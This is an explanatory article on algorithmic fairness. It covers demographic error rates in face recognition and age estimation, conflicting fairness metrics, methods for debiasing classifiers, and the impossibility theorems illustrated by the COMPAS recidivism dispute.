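Age also affects misses because faces change over time. Grother reports that a Clearview AI algorithm from February 2024, searching a gallery of 1.6 million people, missed 15.5% of females and 22.3% of males ten years after they were first photographed as young teenagers. The algorithm was most accurate for people aged 30 to 60. Men were easier to recognise than women, except in the teenage years. Some other algorithms did much better.

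### Small error rates in large searches

Vendors and some researchers argue that the best algorithms now make so few errors that the ratios between groups' error rates hardly matter. The algorithms have improved, and according to the Federation of American Scientists, the best one in March 2026 missed only one match in 500 between mugshots at a threshold that allowed one false match in a million. If a program errs once in a billion comparisons for one group and twice in a billion for another, the difference has no practical importance for somebody unlocking a phone.

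A search, however, makes one comparison for every face in the gallery. If the comparisons are independent, the false positive identification rate is

FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)ᴺ,

where FMR is the false match rate and N is the number of people in the gallery. When the result is small, it is roughly N × FMR. Grother's example is a casino that checks visitors against 500 known cheats, with a false match rate of one in a million. Each innocent visitor has a 1 in 2,000 chance of matching somebody, so with 10,000 visitors the casino gets about five false alarms a day.

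Suppose a program falsely matches 1 pair in 100 million in group A and 23 pairs in 100 million in group B, a ratio of 23, which is the average between West Africans and Eastern Europeans in the table. If the gallery holds a million people from each group, and the program never confuses people across groups, a search for an innocent person returns a false match about 1% of the time in group A and about 21% of the time in group B, even though both per-pair rates would look like zero on a specification sheet.

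The make-up of the gallery also affects how false positives are distributed between groups. Grother describes a gallery with 20,000 people from a group with a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, and 80,000 from a group with a rate of 1 in 10 million. If an operator searches for 1,000 innocent people from each group, the first group gets about 200 false positives and the second gets 8. The first group makes up a fifth of the gallery and half of the searches but receives 96% of the false positives.

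The formula does not fit every system, because operators can raise the threshold as a gallery grows, and some algorithms keep the false positive identification rate roughly constant whatever the gallery's size. Direct measurements are therefore better evidence than calculations. In NIST's tests of one-to-many search, Grother highlights a case in which 1 in 16 searches of East Asian women produced a false match, against about 1 in 1,300 for Eastern European men. But Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka found in 2019 that a few highly accurate search algorithms had no detectable gap in false positives. Security World Market's *Idemia reinforces position with top NIST test results* carries a similar claim from the French vendor Idemia, which advertised its algorithm in August 2026 as "Top Tier in Fairness" on false positives. The defence may well hold for a particular product, but the 358-fold ratio for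 the most accurate matching algorithm of March 2025 shows that it does not hold for accurate products in general.

Low error rates also depend on good photographs and a strict threshold. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the best algorithm for mugshots missed about one match in 30 when comparing kiosk photographs with visa pictures, up from one in 500 on mugshots. The American Civil Liberties Union ran photographs of members of Congress through Amazon's Rekognition, which wrongly matched 28 of them, disproportionately people of colour, with mugshots. Amazon replied that the testers had used the default confidence threshold of 80%, whereas it recommended 99% for police work. This was a fair criticism of the test, but a police force could also have left the default in place.

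Many police searches, including some that led to wrongful arrests, use no threshold. The program returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, say 50, and an officer reviews them. Every search for somebody who is not in the gallery then produces false candidates, whatever the person's group, and the outcome depends on the reviewer. People are often poor at this task, and they tend to be worse with faces of other races. By March 2026, there were at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States after a mistaken face match, mostly of Black people. These cases show real harm, but they can't be used to calculate a rate for each group because nobody has a full count of searches or mistakes.

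### Age estimation

Age estimators are used to decide whether somebody may buy alcohol or open an account. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) describes how NIST tests them on several kinds of official photograph. The basic measure is the mean absolute error, the average number of years by which estimates are too high or too low. In October 2024, the leading algorithm, from Idemia, had an average error of 2.4 years on mugshots and 2.8 on application photographs, according to Biometric Update's *Age estimation leaders emerge in NIST evaluation*. The algorithm also did best in the comparison of men and women from six regions, with little variation between the groups.

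Mean absolute error doesn't show whether a program guesses too old or too young. If a program guesses everyone in one group three years too old and everyone in another three years too young, its mean absolute error is three years for both, but it lets children through in the first group and turns adults away in the second. NIST therefore also publishes the average signed error for each group and runs a test called Challenge 25, based on the practice of asking anyone who looks under 25 for identification. A false positive is a person aged 14 to 17 whom the program judges to be over 25, and a false negative is a person who is old enough but whom the program judges too young.

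Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* gives the Onfido algorithm's false negative rate in the May 2026 results as 6.0% for women and 12.8% for men, so men were about twice as likely to be wrongly held back. These were among the lowest rates that NIST had recorded. The vendor Dermalog had the lowest false positive rate, at 1.7%, plus or minus one percentage point. Another vendor, Innovatrics, had only just brought its average error for East African men and women below 3.5 years, the point at which NIST's colour-coding marks a result as a concern. Its errors for men from East Asia and Eastern Europe were already low.

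Errors also differ by age, so any single ranking is fragile. Idemia ranks first on an average error that gives equal weight to 13 ages and both sexes. Singal (2026), in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case*, reported that the order of the algorithms changes with the weight given to each age, the groups compared and the age threshold. A shop that sells alcohol and a website for teenagers could have good reason to choose different products.

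### When fairness measures disagree

The choice of threshold can remove most of the measured gap between groups before anyone calculates the single fairness number that regulators and buyers often want for a face recognition system. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) notes that the international standard ISO/IEC 19795-10 recommends one threshold for all groups. Many academic papers instead set a separate threshold for each group, which makes a system look fairer than it is because real systems nearly always use a single threshold.

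Even with one threshold, researchers summarise error rates in different ways. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) describes four measures that each combine false matches and false non-matches. The Fairness Discrepancy Rate uses the largest difference between groups, and the Inequity Rate uses the largest ratio. The Worst-case Error-Rate Metric divides the worst group's rate by the geometric mean of all groups' rates. GARBE uses the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality.

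A made-up case shows how these can conflict. Two algorithms, P and Q, have the following false matches per 100,000 pairs in four groups, and identical false non-match rates in every group. The Gini coefficient follows NIST's definition, the average gap between two groups divided by the average rate.

| | Algorithm P | Algorithm Q | Fairer algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| False matches in the four groups | 1, 10, 10, 10 | 5, 5, 5, 20 | |
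| Largest difference | 9 | 15 | P |
| Largest ratio | 10 | 4 | Q |
| Worst group / geometric mean | 1.8 | 2.8 | P |
| Gini coefficient | 0.58 | 0.86 | P |

Q looks fairer by the largest ratio because P produces unusually few false matches for one group. Most people would probably still choose P, because its worst-off group has half as many false matches as Q's, and under Q one group has four times as many errors as everybody else. The largest difference can also mislead. It is tiny when one group has one false match in a million and another has 100 in a million, although that gap would be obvious in a search of a large gallery.

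Researchers have found such conflicts in real systems. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026) applied a range of common measures to face recognition models, introduced an index of how much the measures conflict, and concluded that fairness evaluation is "inherently unstable under current practices". Sanon (2026), in *Certifying fairness in face recognition*, describes research by the company Fime and academic partners that also found no single measure reliable. A vendor that may choose its own measure can therefore often find one that makes its system look fair. As a safeguard, Grother and colleagues proposed in 2019 publishing both error rates for every group, at the threshold the system uses in practice.

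## How do debiasing methods work?

A developer who has chosen a measure and found a gap can change the training data, the training process, or the outputs of the finished classifier. The choice often depends on what the developer controls. According to *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu, 2023), changing the data suits someone who has the data but perhaps not the model, whereas changing the training requires access to the model. A bank that has bought a finished program, for example, can usually change only how it uses the scores.

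Some methods use the protected attribute only in training, while others require it for each new person being classified. None of them can detect a label that measures the wrong thing, such as healthcare costs instead of medical need.

### Before training: weights, copies and new examples

Reweighting gives training examples different weights so that group and outcome are no longer associated. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, compare how common each combination of group and label is with how common it would be if the two were independent. The weight is the ratio of the second figure to the first:

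w(a, y) = P(a) P(y) / P(a, y)

The running example has 2,000 people, 1,000 in each group, and 700 (35%) are truly positive. If group and outcome were independent, positive members of group A would make up 0.5 × 0.35 = 17.5% of everyone. They actually make up 25%, so each of them gets a weight of 17.5 / 25 = 0.70.

| Combination | People | Share if independent | Actual share | Weight | Weighted count |
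|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, positive | 500 | 17.5% | 25% | 0.70 | 350 |
| A, negative | 500 | 32.5% | 25% | 1.30 | 650 |
| B, positive | 200 | 17.5% | 10% | 1.75 | 350 |
| B, negative | 800 | 32.5% | 40% | 0.81 | 650 |

In the weighted data, 35% of each group is positive, the same as the overall share before weighting, so knowing someone's group gives no information about their label. Training then proceeds as usual, except that it multiplies each person's error by their weight. The finished classifier doesn't need anyone's group as an input. Kamiran and Calders wanted this property because using someone's group to make a decision can amount to reverse discrimination, for which an organisation may be legally liable.

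Some training algorithms can't use weights. Resampling gets the same effect by copying some people's records and dropping others until the four combinations have 350, 650, 350 and 650 records. The developer can pick which records to copy or drop at random, or start with those near the borderline between yes and no. A common variant makes all four combinations the same size, which also removes the association but raises the overall share of positives from 35% to 50%.

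Kamiran and Calders also describe a more intrusive method, called massaging, that changes the labels themselves. In the running example, it would relabel 150 positive people in group A as negative and 150 negative people in group B as positive, leaving 350 positives in each group. A preliminary model ranks everyone by their chance of being positive, and the method relabels the most borderline people first to lose as little accuracy as possible.

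All these changes to the data aim at demographic parity. They assume that a classifier trained on data without the association will produce outputs without it, but this assumption can fail. Suppose the inputs identify group A's positives perfectly but contain no information about who is positive in group B. In the weighted data, everyone in group B has a 35% chance of being positive. A classifier that flags anyone with a chance above 50% will flag all 500 of group A's positives, half of that group, and nobody in group B.

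Weighting can make a classifier depend heavily on a few people when their combination of group and label is rare. If only 5 of the 1,000 people in group B were positive, for example, each would get a weight of about 50, and whatever those five happened to have in common would strongly affect the classifier. Weighting also has little effect on a large neural network that fits its training data perfectly, because an error of zero multiplied by any weight is still zero.

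Data augmentation creates new examples instead of copying old ones. Two general-purpose versions are among the methods that Tan and colleagues compare. RandAugment applies randomly chosen changes, such as a rotation or a shift in brightness, to each photograph. Mixup blends two photographs and their labels in the same proportion:

x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ and ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ, with λ between 0 and 1.

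Neither method uses the protected attribute. They can narrow a gap if the network's errors on a group come from relying on incidental details such as lighting, but there is no reason to expect them to correct for a biased label.

Other methods create artificial examples for particular groups. *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes Fair-SMOTE, which generates records until every combination of group and outcome is equally common, and also removes ambiguous records. For faces, *Fair Contrastive Learning for Facial Attribute Classification* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2022) mentions a method that uses an image generator to produce a balanced training set. Both methods depend on the artificial examples resembling real members of the group. This is hardest to achieve for the groups with the least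 data, which most need new examples.

A developer can also change the inputs. The Disparate Impact Remover adjusts each input so that its values are distributed more similarly across groups, while keeping the order of people within each group. With a full adjustment, a woman who earns more than 90% of women would get the same adjusted income as a man who earns more than 90% of men. The program has to adjust every new applicant's inputs in the same way, so it needs data on their group at decision time. The method also assumes that people with the same rank in their own group are comparable, which may be false if the original difference in income affects, say, their ability to repay a loan.

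### Penalties and constraints during training

The simplest way to change the training is to add the gap between groups to the quantity that training minimises:

minimise (1/n) Σᵢ R(h(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λ |s̄_A − s̄_B|

Here s̄_A and s̄_B are the average scores in the two groups, and λ sets how much accuracy the developer will give up to close the gap. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary training. As written, the penalty targets demographic parity. Averaging only over people whose true label is positive targets equal opportunity instead. Prejudice Remover and GapReg are two published methods of this kind, with different penalty terms. Such methods need the protected attribute in training but not necessarily afterwards.

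The penalty uses scores instead of yes-or-no answers because training changes a network in tiny steps. A tiny step rarely turns a no into a yes, so counting the yeses doesn't show which direction to move in. But two groups with the same average score can still have different shares of people above the threshold. Suppose 40% of group A score 0.85 and the rest score 0.10, while everyone in group B scores 0.40. Both averages are 0.40, so the penalty is zero, but at a threshold of 0.5 the classifier flags 40% of group A and nobody in group B.

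Constrained optimisation sets a limit on the gap in the actual answers. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, look for the classifier with the fewest errors that satisfies, for demographic parity,

|P(Ŷ = 1 | G = a) − P(Ŷ = 1)| ≤ ε for every group a.

Their algorithm turns this problem into a series of ordinary weighted ones:

1. Train a classifier with no fairness term.
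2. Measure how often it says yes to each group. Add a surcharge to the cost of a yes in groups that get too many, and give a discount in groups that get too few.
3. Train again with the new costs.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the average of the classifiers so far is close enough to the best solution.

Suppose that after some rounds of the running example, the algorithm adds a penalty of 0.2 for flagging anyone in group A and subtracts 0.2 for flagging anyone in group B. Wrongly flagging someone in group A now carries a penalty of 1.2 instead of 1. Failing to flag a truly positive person there carries a penalty of 1, but flagging them carries 0.2, so flagging them correctly reduces the penalty by only 0.8. The round is therefore equivalent to ordinary training with weights of 0.8 for A's positives, 1.2 for A's negatives, 1.2 for B's positives and 0.8 for B's negatives. Reweighting shifts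 the weights in the same directions, but it computes them once, from the labels, whereas this algorithm keeps changing them in response to the classifier's predictions. If the added penalty rose above 1, flagging a truly positive person in group A would carry a larger penalty than missing them, and that round would treat them as negative.

The result is usually a collection of classifiers, and the program picks one at random for each decision. Two people with identical records can therefore get different answers. Agarwal and colleagues also offer a version that tries a grid of penalties and keeps one classifier, with some loss of accuracy or fairness. The grid is practical for two groups, but with four groups it needs three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equalised odds.

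The method also handles equalised odds, equal opportunity and accuracy parity, but not predictive parity or calibration, because those two are conditions on the people who receive a certain answer or score, and that group changes whenever the classifier does. The method needs the protected attribute only in training. It also works with almost any training algorithm, because the version in the software library Fairlearn only has to call the algorithm's standard functions for training and prediction, as *BiMi Sheets* (2025) explains.

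The theoretical guarantee assumes that the underlying algorithm finds the best classifier for each set of weights, which no one can ensure for a neural network. The limit on the gap also holds for new people only up to a statistical error, which for most types of classifier shrinks with the square root of the number of training examples in the group. The error for a group of 100 people is therefore about ten times that for a group of 10,000. Equalised odds leaves fewer examples for each estimate, because the algorithm has to estimate rates separately for the positive and negative members of each group.

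### Adversarial training

Adversarial training adds a second neural network, the adversary, which learns to predict a person's group from the classifier's output. Training adjusts the classifier to predict the outcome well and to make the adversary's predictions worse. If even the best possible adversary predicts the group no better with the output than without it, the output contains no information about the group.

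In *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018), the fairness measure depends on what the adversary receives. For demographic parity, it receives only the classifier's score. For equalised odds, it also receives the true answer, so the score helps it only if the score reveals something about the group that the true answer does not. For equal opportunity, the developer trains the adversary only on people whose true answer is positive.

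At each step, training moves the classifier's weights W against the direction

∇L_P − proj(∇L_P onto ∇L_A) − α∇L_A,

where L_P is the classifier's error, L_A is the adversary's error, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to W, the direction in which an error rises fastest. The first term is ordinary training. The second removes the part of that step that lies along the adversary's gradient, since it could otherwise help the adversary. The third makes the adversary's error larger, and the developer sets its strength with α.

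Zhang and colleagues illustrate the effect with artificial data. A classifier receives a person's group r, which is 0 or 1, and a measurement u, which is one unit higher on average in group 1. Ordinary training produced a score based on 0.7u + 0.7r. Training with an adversary changed this to 0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6. The negative weight on r cancels the average difference in u, so the score no longer depends on the group. This correction requires r at decision time. If u were the classifier's only input, it would have to ignore u to reach demographic parity.

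The proof that adversarial training works assumes that the adversary is strong enough to find any remaining information and that both networks settle on a stable solution. It also assumes error functions of a convenient shape, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge neural networks usually lack. When they aimed for equalised odds, their first models often came out closer to demographic parity. They fixed this by gradually increasing α and reducing the step size. They describe the method as "hard to get right and often touchy".

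Other versions apply the adversary to the network's representation, the list of numbers that an inner layer computes from the input, so that developers can reuse the representation for other tasks. A weak adversary is especially risky here because a later classifier could use any information about the protected attribute that remains in the representation. Reddy, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Algorithms in Representation Learning through Fairness Metrics*, found that such information did remain after debiasing.

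### Training for the worst-off group

Penalties, constraints and adversaries all aim to make groups equal. GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) aims to improve results for the group with the highest error:

minimise over θ: max over g of E[R(h_θ(X), Y) | group g]

Here θ stands for the model's weights. Each group is usually a combination of an attribute and a label. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a classifier that identifies blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs show blond men, so a network can do well on average by treating a male face as evidence against blond hair.

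The algorithm gives each group a weight, starting with equal weights. Whenever it processes an example from a group, it multiplies that group's weight by exp(η × error), where η is a small step size, and rescales all the weights so they add up to 1. It then scales the model's update by the group's weight. Suppose two groups have errors of 0.2 and 1.0, and η is 0.1. After ten updates for each group, the weights have moved from 50% each to 31% and 69%. If the model improves on the second group, that group's weight grows more slowly.

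A simpler alternative is to give small groups larger fixed weights, but a small group may be easy to classify and a large one hard. Sagawa and colleagues also proved that, for the kind of error function neural networks have, there may be no set of fixed weights that achieves the lowest possible worst-group error. In a two-example case they constructed, worst-group training achieves a worst error of 0.6, while minimising any weighted average produces a worst error of 1.0.

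GroupDRO needs the protected attribute only during training. It stops working if the network fits its training data perfectly, which large networks often do. Every group's training error is then close to zero, so the worst group's error is almost the same as the average, even if the network still misclassifies many new photographs of blond men. Developers therefore have to prevent a perfect fit by stopping training early or by penalising large weights much more strongly than usual. They can also add C/√n_g to each group's error, where n_g is the size of the group and C is a constant they tune. This gives priority to small groups, whose training error is usually a poorer guide to their error on new people.

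Minimizing the maximum group error can also be a problem if one group's labels are noisy. Training can't bring that group's error down to the level of the others, so the algorithm will keep giving it more weight, which makes the classifier worse for the other groups.

### Contrastive learning

Contrastive learning changes the representation by comparing examples. In its standard form, training pulls together the representations of images with the same label and pushes apart those with different labels. Suppose the task is to detect bags under the eyes, and in the training data most people with them are men and most people without them are women. Training then pushes the representation of a man with bags under his eyes away from those of mostly women, so the network can reduce its error partly by encoding gender.

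Park and colleagues remove this incentive by comparing each image only with differently labelled images from the same group. For an image i, with representation zᵢ, the error to minimise is

−(1/|P(i)|) Σ over p in P(i) of log [ exp(zᵢ·z_p/τ) / Σ over n in N(i) of exp(zᵢ·z_n/τ) ]

P(i) contains the images with the same label, from any group. N(i) contains the images with a different label but the same protected attribute. The constant τ controls how sharply training distinguishes between similar and less similar images. In the example, training now pushes the man away only from men without bags under their eyes. Gender can't help separate him from them, because they are all men. Encoding gender would also make him less similar to women who share his label, which would increase the error. A second version averages the error separately within each combination of group and label, so that the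 largest combination doesn't dominate.

After this stage, the developer freezes the representation and trains a simple classifier on it in the ordinary way. The protected attribute is needed only to learn the representation. The method assumes that every group contains enough people with each label. Park and colleagues left heavy make-up out of their experiments because the test data included only 22 men wearing it. Their method doesn't directly enforce any of the parity measures, so the final classifier can still have a gap if the representation retains some information about the group or works less well for one group.

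### After training: thresholds and the last layer

A developer who can't retrain a classifier can still set a different threshold for each group. If the scores vary smoothly, there is always a pair of thresholds that achieves demographic parity and another that achieves equal opportunity.

Equalised odds is harder because the true and false positive rates must both match across groups. Both rates rise as the threshold falls, tracing a curve for each group called the ROC curve. If the classifier is more accurate for group A, the two curves may not cross at any useful point. Hardt and colleagues solve this by choosing at random between two thresholds. For example, a developer might want both groups to have the rates that one threshold produces in group B, a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 20%.

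| Group A | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Strict threshold | 60% | 10% |
| Lenient threshold | 80% | 30% |
| A coin toss between the two | 70% | 20% |

In group A, everyone above the strict threshold gets a yes, everyone below the lenient one gets a no, and a coin toss decides for the people in between. A single threshold might have given group A a true positive rate of 75% with the same 20% false positive rate, so the method reaches equality partly by making results worse for group A.

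Setting up this approach requires only the score, group and true answer for a sample of people, so it suits programs whose inner workings are secret. Using it also requires the group of every new person, which the law restricts in some settings. Hardt and colleagues proved that if the original score is close to the best possible one, adjusting it afterwards gives nearly the best classifier that satisfies equalised odds. If the original score is poor, this guarantee doesn't apply, and retraining might do much better.

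If a program gives only yes-or-no answers, the developer can still change some of them at random. For two groups, a simple optimisation finds four probabilities, one for each combination of group and original answer. In the running example, a developer could reach demographic parity by cancelling 180 of group A's 500 flags, which would bring both groups to 32%. If those flags were chosen at random, 144 of them would have been right and 36 wrong, so accuracy over the 2,000 people would fall from 80% to 74.6%. With informative scores, the developer could lose less accuracy by cancelling the 180 lowest-scoring flags, fewer of which would have been right. Reject option classification similarly changes only the answers about which the classifier is least certain, and tends to give favourable ones to the disadvantaged group and unfavourable ones to the other group.

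Retraining the last layer falls between changing the training and adjusting the outputs. A typical image classifier computes a list of features f(x) in its earlier layers, and its last layer combines them into a score, w·f(x) + b. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) keeps f fixed and refits w and b on a small set of examples where every combination of group and label is equally common. In the hair-colour example, the earlier layers may have learned features for both hair colour and gender. Gender doesn't predict hair colour in the balanced set, so the gender features get less weight. Refitting takes little compute because the last layer of a common image network has about 2,000 weights per output, compared with more than 20 million in the rest of the network.

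The method needs the protected attribute only for the balanced set. It assumes that the earlier layers already contain the features needed to classify every group. If a face recognition network never learned to distinguish between members of a group, recombining its existing features will not add the missing detail.

The table compares the main methods.

| Method | Target | When it needs the protected attribute | Weak point |
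|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting, resampling, massaging | Demographic parity | Training | Outputs can differ even when the weighted labels don't; rare combinations count too heavily |
| RandAugment, Mixup | General accuracy | Never | No help if the gap comes from biased labels |
| Artificial examples for each group | Equal numbers in each combination of group and label | Training | Examples may be unrealistic where real data are scarce |
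| Adjusting inputs by rank | Demographic parity | Training and decision | Equal ranks may not mean equal chances |
| Penalty on the gap | Demographic parity, equal opportunity or equalised odds | Training | Average scores may match when answers don't |
| Constrained optimisation | Most parity measures, but not predictive parity or calibration | Training | Small groups; random differences between identical people |
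| Adversarial training | Demographic parity, equal opportunity or equalised odds | Training; sometimes decision | Weak adversary or unstable training |
| GroupDRO | Worst-group accuracy | Training | Networks that fit the training data perfectly; noisy labels |
| Contrastive learning | Less group information in the representation | Training | Too few people with some combination of group and label |
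| Group thresholds | Demographic parity, equal opportunity or equalised odds | Setting thresholds and decision | Poor scores; group unknown or unusable at decision time |
| Retraining the last layer | Worst-group accuracy | Retraining | Earlier layers lack the features a group needs |

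## Can a classifier be fair by every measure at once?

Each debiasing method aims to equalize one or two measures across groups. Combining methods cannot equalize every measure if the groups have different base rates and the classifier makes any mistakes, however much data it is trained on. This can be proved in a few lines of algebra.

Let p be a group's base rate, TPR and FPR its true and false positive rates, and PPV (positive predictive value) the share of its yes answers that are correct. In a group of N people, the classifier makes N × p × TPR correct flags and N × (1 − p) × FPR wrong ones. By the definition of PPV, the ratio of wrong flags to correct ones is (1 − PPV)/PPV, so

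(1 − p) × FPR = p × TPR × (1 − PPV)/PPV.

Dividing by 1 − p gives the identity that Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used to analyse COMPAS:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR.

If two groups have the same PPV and TPR, only p/(1 − p) differs on the right side of the equation, so their false positive rates must differ.

The classifier in the running example satisfied equalised odds, but its flags were right 80% of the time in group A and only 50% in group B. Suppose a regulator demands 80% in both groups, and the true positive rate stays at 80%. The identity then gives a false positive rate of 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% for group A, where the base rate is 50%, and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5% for group B, where it is 20%. The classifier would still flag 160 truly positive people in group B, but it could wrongly flag only 40 of the other 800. Even if it caught all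 200 true positives, its false positive rate in group B could be at most 6.25%, so it could never match group A's 20%.

### The two theorems

*Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) gives Chouldechova's theorem in exact form. If base rates differ between groups, a classifier that gives a fixed yes or no to each input cannot satisfy both equalised odds and predictive parity unless it is perfect. Predictive parity here means that among people who get a yes, the same share are truly positive in each group, and likewise among people who get a no. If it covered only the yes answers, an imperfect classifier could satisfy both conditions by never flagging anyone wrongly and missing the same share of true positives in each group.

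*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* proves a similar result for scores, using three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: in each group, a share v of the people with score v are truly positive.
- Balance for the negative class: truly negative people have the same average score in each group.
- Balance for the positive class: truly positive people have the same average score in each group.

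A scoring method can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the available information predicts everyone's true answer with certainty.

The proof starts from calibration, which makes the average score in each group equal to its base rate, p. Let x be the average score of truly negative people and y that of truly positive people. The balance conditions require x and y each to be the same in both groups, so (1 − p)x + py = p holds in each group with the same x and y. In the running example, this gives 0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5 for group A and 0.8x + 0.2y = 0.2 for group B. The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and have many solutions. The conditions can then all be met, but a classifier may still not meet them, as Hedden's rooms of coins showed.

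Demographic parity conflicts with equalised odds for a similar reason. A group's share of yes answers is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. If TPR and FPR are equal across groups, the shares differ by the gap in base rates times (TPR − FPR). In the running example, this difference is 0.3 × 0.6, or 18 percentage points. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, 2026) therefore recommends checking base rates before enforcing demographic parity.

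*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that when base rates differ, no imperfect but informative score can satisfy even two of demographic parity, equalised odds and calibration across the whole range of scores. It also proves that no finite checklist of criteria can certify a classifier as fair. Whenever the data for two groups differ at all, even if base rates are equal, some further criterion will detect the difference, though it may be one that nobody has reason to care about.

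### The COMPAS dispute

These theorems grew out of the argument over COMPAS. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* followed 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, for two years after they received a score from 1 to 10. It counted a score of 5 or more as a flag.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of reoffending | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
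| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Flags that were correct (PPV) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its charge of bias on the two error rates. Northpointe, the developer, replied that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp defended the score on similar grounds in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (2016). Police rearrested 29% of white and 35% of Black defendants rated low risk, 53% and 56% of those rated medium risk, and 73% and 75% of those rated high risk. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues likewise found in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) that 60% of white and 61% of Black defendants with a score of seven reoffended.

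Flores and his co-authors also objected that ProPublica had merged the medium and high categories, but the merger does not explain the result. When ProPublica counted only "high" scores as flags, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be false positives, and Chouldechova found unequal error rates across the whole range of thresholds. A stronger objection was that Broward County applied the score to people awaiting trial, although Northpointe had developed it for people on probation or parole. This is a criticism of how the county used COMPAS as much as of ProPublica's test.

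Different base rates explain only part of the gap in false positive rates. By the identity, if Black defendants had the same TPR (52%) and PPV (59%) as white defendants but kept their own base rate, their false positive rate would be about 38%, compared with 23.5% for white defendants. The actual rate was 44.9% because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders (72%). Its flags were slightly more reliable for Black defendants, but this offset only part of the increase. Some gap was therefore unavoidable under predictive parity, but its size was not fixed.

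Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a data-processing mistake that had inflated the overall rate of reoffending from 36.2% to 45.1%. The base rates and PPVs in the table are therefore too high. The mistake hardly affected the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

COMPAS also did worse by its defenders' standard when people were grouped by sex. ProPublica estimated that 47.5% of women rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men with the same rating. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

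### Is near-equality enough?

The theorems concern exact equality, but few people would call a classifier unfair over a gap of one percentage point. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, calculated which combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and PPV are possible if each can differ between groups by a few points. With a tolerance of five points, they found many possible combinations when base rates differed by less than 20 points.

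The running example has a larger difference, 30 points, but a sufficiently accurate classifier could still meet that tolerance:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 80% | 85% |
| False positive rate | 8% | 3% |
| PPV | 91% | 88% |

This requires a false positive rate far below the original 20%. An innocent person in group A would still be 2.7 times as likely to be flagged as an innocent person in group B.

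Bell and colleagues then looked for solutions in five real datasets. For employment in New York, where base rates by race ranged from 42% to 50%, they could meet all three constraints no matter how many people the classifier selected. For a Ukrainian-language exam, where the base rates were 4.3% for female students and 10.7% for male students, they found no solution, although the gap was only six points. The identity helps explain this, because the factor p/(1 − p) is 2.7 times as large at 10.7% as at 4.3%, but only 1.4 times as large at 50% as at 42%.

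Their search used the true outcomes to decide whom to select, so it showed that a fair selection existed, but not that a developer could find it from the information available beforehand. Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder (2022) offer a practical method in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*. It adjusts a classifier's outputs to come as close as possible to satisfying demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity together. They report improvements on all three with little loss of performance.

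All of this is consistent with the theorems. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* also proves that nearly satisfying all three of its conditions requires either nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. How near is near enough in practice depends on how accurate the classifier is and how its errors affect people.

### Choosing a measure by the harm

If fairness measures conflict, an organisation can prioritise the one that tracks the most serious harm. In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (2020), Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani equalise true positive rates in programmes that offer help, but put more weight on false positives in punitive decisions such as denying bail. Calibration matters most for a doctor who applies one threshold to every patient's clinical score (*Data Governance for Generative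 and Agentic AI*, 2026).

Chouldechova shows how to calculate the harm from unequal false positive rates. If a high-risk label adds a fixed amount to a penalty, then among people who do not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between two groups is that amount times the gap in their false positive rates. By ProPublica's figures, if the label added 12 months, Black defendants who did not reoffend would serve about two and a half months more on average than white defendants who did not.

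This approach works well when a classifier has one use and one main victim. It gives a less clear answer when the same score sends some people to jail and others to a support programme, or when several groups bear different harms. In a bail decision, a false positive harms the defendant but a false negative can harm a future victim, and no formula can settle how much weight each harm should get. Public bodies still have to choose, as Amsterdam did for its welfare investigations.

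### Are the base rates themselves fair?

Critics of the impossibility argument also question its premise that base rates differ between groups. A difference in the data can come from biased recording, for example if police arrest a larger share of one group's reoffenders. No imperfect classifier can then satisfy all the measures when judged against arrest records. But if the two groups' true reoffending rates are equal, the theorems don't rule out a classifier that satisfies all the measures when judged against actual behavior.

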